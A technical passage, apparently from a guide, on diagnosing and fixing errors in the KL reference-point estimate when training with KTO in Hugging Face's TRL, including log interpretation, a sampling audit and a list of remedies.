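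Hugging Face's changelog for TRL also lists a fix for an auxiliary loss whose coefficient was 0 in the KTO trainer and three other trainers. That loss spreads work evenly across the experts in a mixture-of-experts model and is unrelated to the reference point. The titles of these fixes don't show how much any of the faults affected trained models.

A comment in the 2025 code describes chunks of the total batch size, but the code uses the batch size per device. Earlier versions may therefore have built mismatched pairs across the whole effective batch. Because the answers move by only one place, each microbatch would then have included about one answer from outside it.

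The 2025 code still builds the mismatched pairs for the evaluation data in chunks of the training batch size, even if evaluation uses a different batch size. Setting the two sizes equal avoids the problem.

Errors in a hand-written implementation can look like a bad reference point. In a forum post, *Verify the correctness of implementation of KTO*, a user trained GPT-2 with a hand-written loop and asked why the loss and rewards kept fluctuating. Two things in the code could explain this, and neither involves the KL estimate.

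The loss for an undesirable answer is 1 − 5σ(β · (ẑ0 − r)), so it starts at −1.5, while the loss for a desirable answer starts at 0.5. Even before any training, the average loss can therefore differ between batches by up to 2, depending on their mix of labels. The factor of 5 also gives undesirable answers five times the weight of desirable ones, which is far outside the recommended range unless desirable answers are about five times as common.

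The second fault is in the mask that is supposed to exclude the prompt. It covers the length of the longest prompt in the batch. If the tokenizer pads on the right, as GPT-2's does by default, the mask also hides the beginning of the answer to every shorter prompt. The log-ratio then depends on which other prompts are in the batch.

### Reading the log

TRL multiplies the logged rewards by β but not "kl". At β = 0.1, a reward of 0.9 for desirable answers means a log-ratio of 9 nats, which is above a "kl" of 3. A user who compares 0.9 with 3 directly will think desirable answers have fallen below the reference point.

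The logged KL curve is also smoother than the estimates behind it. The 2025 code clamps each estimate at zero, then averages all the estimates since the last log entry, which by default covers ten steps. Suppose the unclamped estimates, each an average over mismatched pairs, vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 nats. After clamping, ten of them average about 2.0 nats, give or take 0.9, so the log shows a fairly steady KL of about 2 although the unclamped average is zero. Logging every step and recording the average before the clamp makes this visible.

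A "kl" stuck at zero is harmless if the policy has barely moved. If the log-ratios for desirable and undesirable answers are also near zero, the learning rate may be too low, or training may have just begun. If they have moved by many nats, the clamp is probably turning a negative average into zero, and estimating the true KL divergence requires answers sampled from the policy. A zero is unsurprising after fine-tuning on the desirable answers or when the data contain only undesirable answers. Hugging Face advises a conservative learning rate in the second case.

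Both log-ratios may also fall together while "kl" stays at zero, which Ethayarajh and colleagues associate with too high a learning rate. Repeating part of the run with a lower rate tests this explanation. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶. Hugging Face recommends a rate between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ overall, but no higher than 10⁻⁶ for most models at β = 0.1, and lower when β is lower. If a run that started at 5 × 10⁻⁶ shows this pattern, the next rate to try is 10⁻⁶.

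When "kl" jumps between steps, either the estimate is noisy or the policy is moving too fast. You can tell which by saving a checkpoint and, with the model fixed, computing the average mismatched log-ratio for fifty different batches. Any variation comes from the choice of examples. If these averages vary by about 4 nats and so does the "kl" curve, the batch is too small. If they vary by 1 nat and the curve by 4, the learning rate is the more likely cause. Jumps at the same place in every epoch suggest a badly ordered file, since TRL reads the examples in the same order each time.

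Sometimes "kl" rises along with both log-ratios. Suppose it reaches 11 nats while the log-ratio averages 14 for desirable answers and 10 for undesirable ones. The policy has become much more likely to write text like the training data, but has learned little about which answers people liked. This may be normal early in training from a base model, which first has to learn the format of an answer.

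If the rise continues, the next step is to compute λ_D · n_D / (λ_U · n_U) and run a few hundred steps from the same checkpoint with a lower λ_D. If the class weights were responsible, both log-ratios will rise more slowly. To test the learning rate, one can halve it and plot "kl" against the gap between the two log-ratios instead of against the step number. If the old and new curves coincide, the learning rate affected only how fast training moved along the curve. Sampling from the policy tests the estimate itself, which is too high if the true KL divergence is lower, say 4.

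One class may also saturate long before the other. Suppose β is 0.1, "kl" is 8, and the log-ratios average +5 for desirable answers and −35 for undesirable ones. At these averages, σ′ is 0.244 for desirable answers and 0.013 for undesirable ones, the latter about 5% of the maximum. If the true KL divergence is 2, using it would raise the undesirable figure to 0.024, still under a tenth of the maximum. The estimate is then a minor cause of the saturation, and the class weights and learning rate are worth checking first. Plotting the individual log-ratios also helps, because a few very long answers can drag the average down to −35 while σ′ is still large for most of the others.

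### From batch size to example weight

Before clamping, the typical error from noise in the reference point is the standard deviation of the mismatched log-ratios divided by the square root of the number of pairs across all devices. The standard deviation can be measured on the frozen checkpoint. An error of Δ nats changes an example's weight by a factor of at most e^(β|Δ|).

For a standard deviation of 8 nats, the results are:

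| Pairs per estimate | Typical error | Largest factor at β = 0.1 | Largest factor at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 nats | 1.49 | 7.4 |
| 16 | 2 nats | 1.22 | 2.7 |
| 64 | 1 nat | 1.11 | 1.65 |

With 16 pairs and β = 0.1, noise of this size changes a weight by at most 22%, which is hardly worth fixing. At β = 0.5, the same error can change it by a factor of 2.7. About one step in three will have a larger error than this typical one. The table also omits the bias from averaging the wrong answers.

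### A cheap audit

Measuring the bias takes a few hundred answers from the policy:

1. Choose about 400 prompts from the training data and save the current policy.
2. Sample one answer per prompt at temperature 1, with top-k and top-p switched off. These settings exclude unlikely tokens, so the answers would no longer come from the distribution in the definition of the KL divergence.
3. Score each answer under the policy and the reference model, and average the log-ratios without clamping.
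4. Compute the mismatched average for the same prompts and their dataset answers, also without clamping.
5. Compare both numbers with "kl" in the log around that checkpoint.

If the log-ratios of the sampled answers have a standard deviation of 12 nats, averaging over 400 answers gives a standard error of 0.6 nats. The forum post's KL formula can reduce the standard error further. It computes the KL divergence between the two models' predictions over the whole vocabulary at each position, then sums over the answer. When the answers are sampled from the policy, this estimate is correct on average and usually less noisy than the log-ratio of the sampled tokens. The post uses mismatched answers instead, so its result does not measure the policy's KL divergence.

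The 2025 trainer can do part of this with its `generate_during_eval` option, which samples answers from both models. However, it samples only for prompts with an undesirable label, and it saves the text without the log-ratios.

Suppose the audit gives a KL divergence of 9 nats, the mismatched average is −1 and the logged "kl" is 1.1. With four pairs per estimate and a standard deviation of 8 nats, the clamp alone would raise an average of −1 to 1.1, so the logged value is consistent with the mismatched pairs. But the reference point is 7.9 nats too low, which can change a weight by a factor of up to 2.2 at β = 0.1 and up to about 50 at β = 0.5.

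The actual effect depends on the answers' log-ratios. If β is 0.1 and the log-ratios average 12 for desirable answers and −15 for undesirable ones, the desirable answers have 1.4 times the weight of the undesirable ones with the logged reference point and 3.2 times with the measured one. Correcting the error would therefore act like more than doubling λ_D. Such a large change may not be an improvement, so it makes sense to try a higher λ_D in a short run before building a better estimator.

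### Remedies, roughly from cheapest to most expensive

1. Shuffle the data, remove a leftover example and shorten overlong prompts.
2. Adjust λ_D or λ_U if the error mainly shifts weight from one class to the other. A fixed weight can't follow an error that grows during training.
3. Set the reference point to zero, with TRL's apo_zero_unpaired loss, if the audit finds a KL divergence close to zero. Hugging Face recommends this loss when the desirable answers are better than what the model would write by default.
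4. Lower β, which shrinks the effect of every error but also lets the policy move further before the loss saturates. The learning rate then needs another search.
5. Replace gradient accumulation with a larger batch per device or more devices, at the price of memory.
6. Change the baseline, for example to BCO's midpoint, which requires a different loss and new tuning.
7. Update the reference model during training. With TRL's sync_ref_model option, the default is to replace the reference weights every 512 steps with a mix of 60% policy and 40% old reference. The log-ratios shrink but don't return to zero.
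8. Repeat the audit throughout training and use the measured KL divergence as the reference point until the next one. With 32 examples per step, 300 new answers every 200 steps add about 5% to the number of answers the models process, although generating an answer takes much longer than scoring one. The value also becomes outdated between audits, faster at high learning rates.
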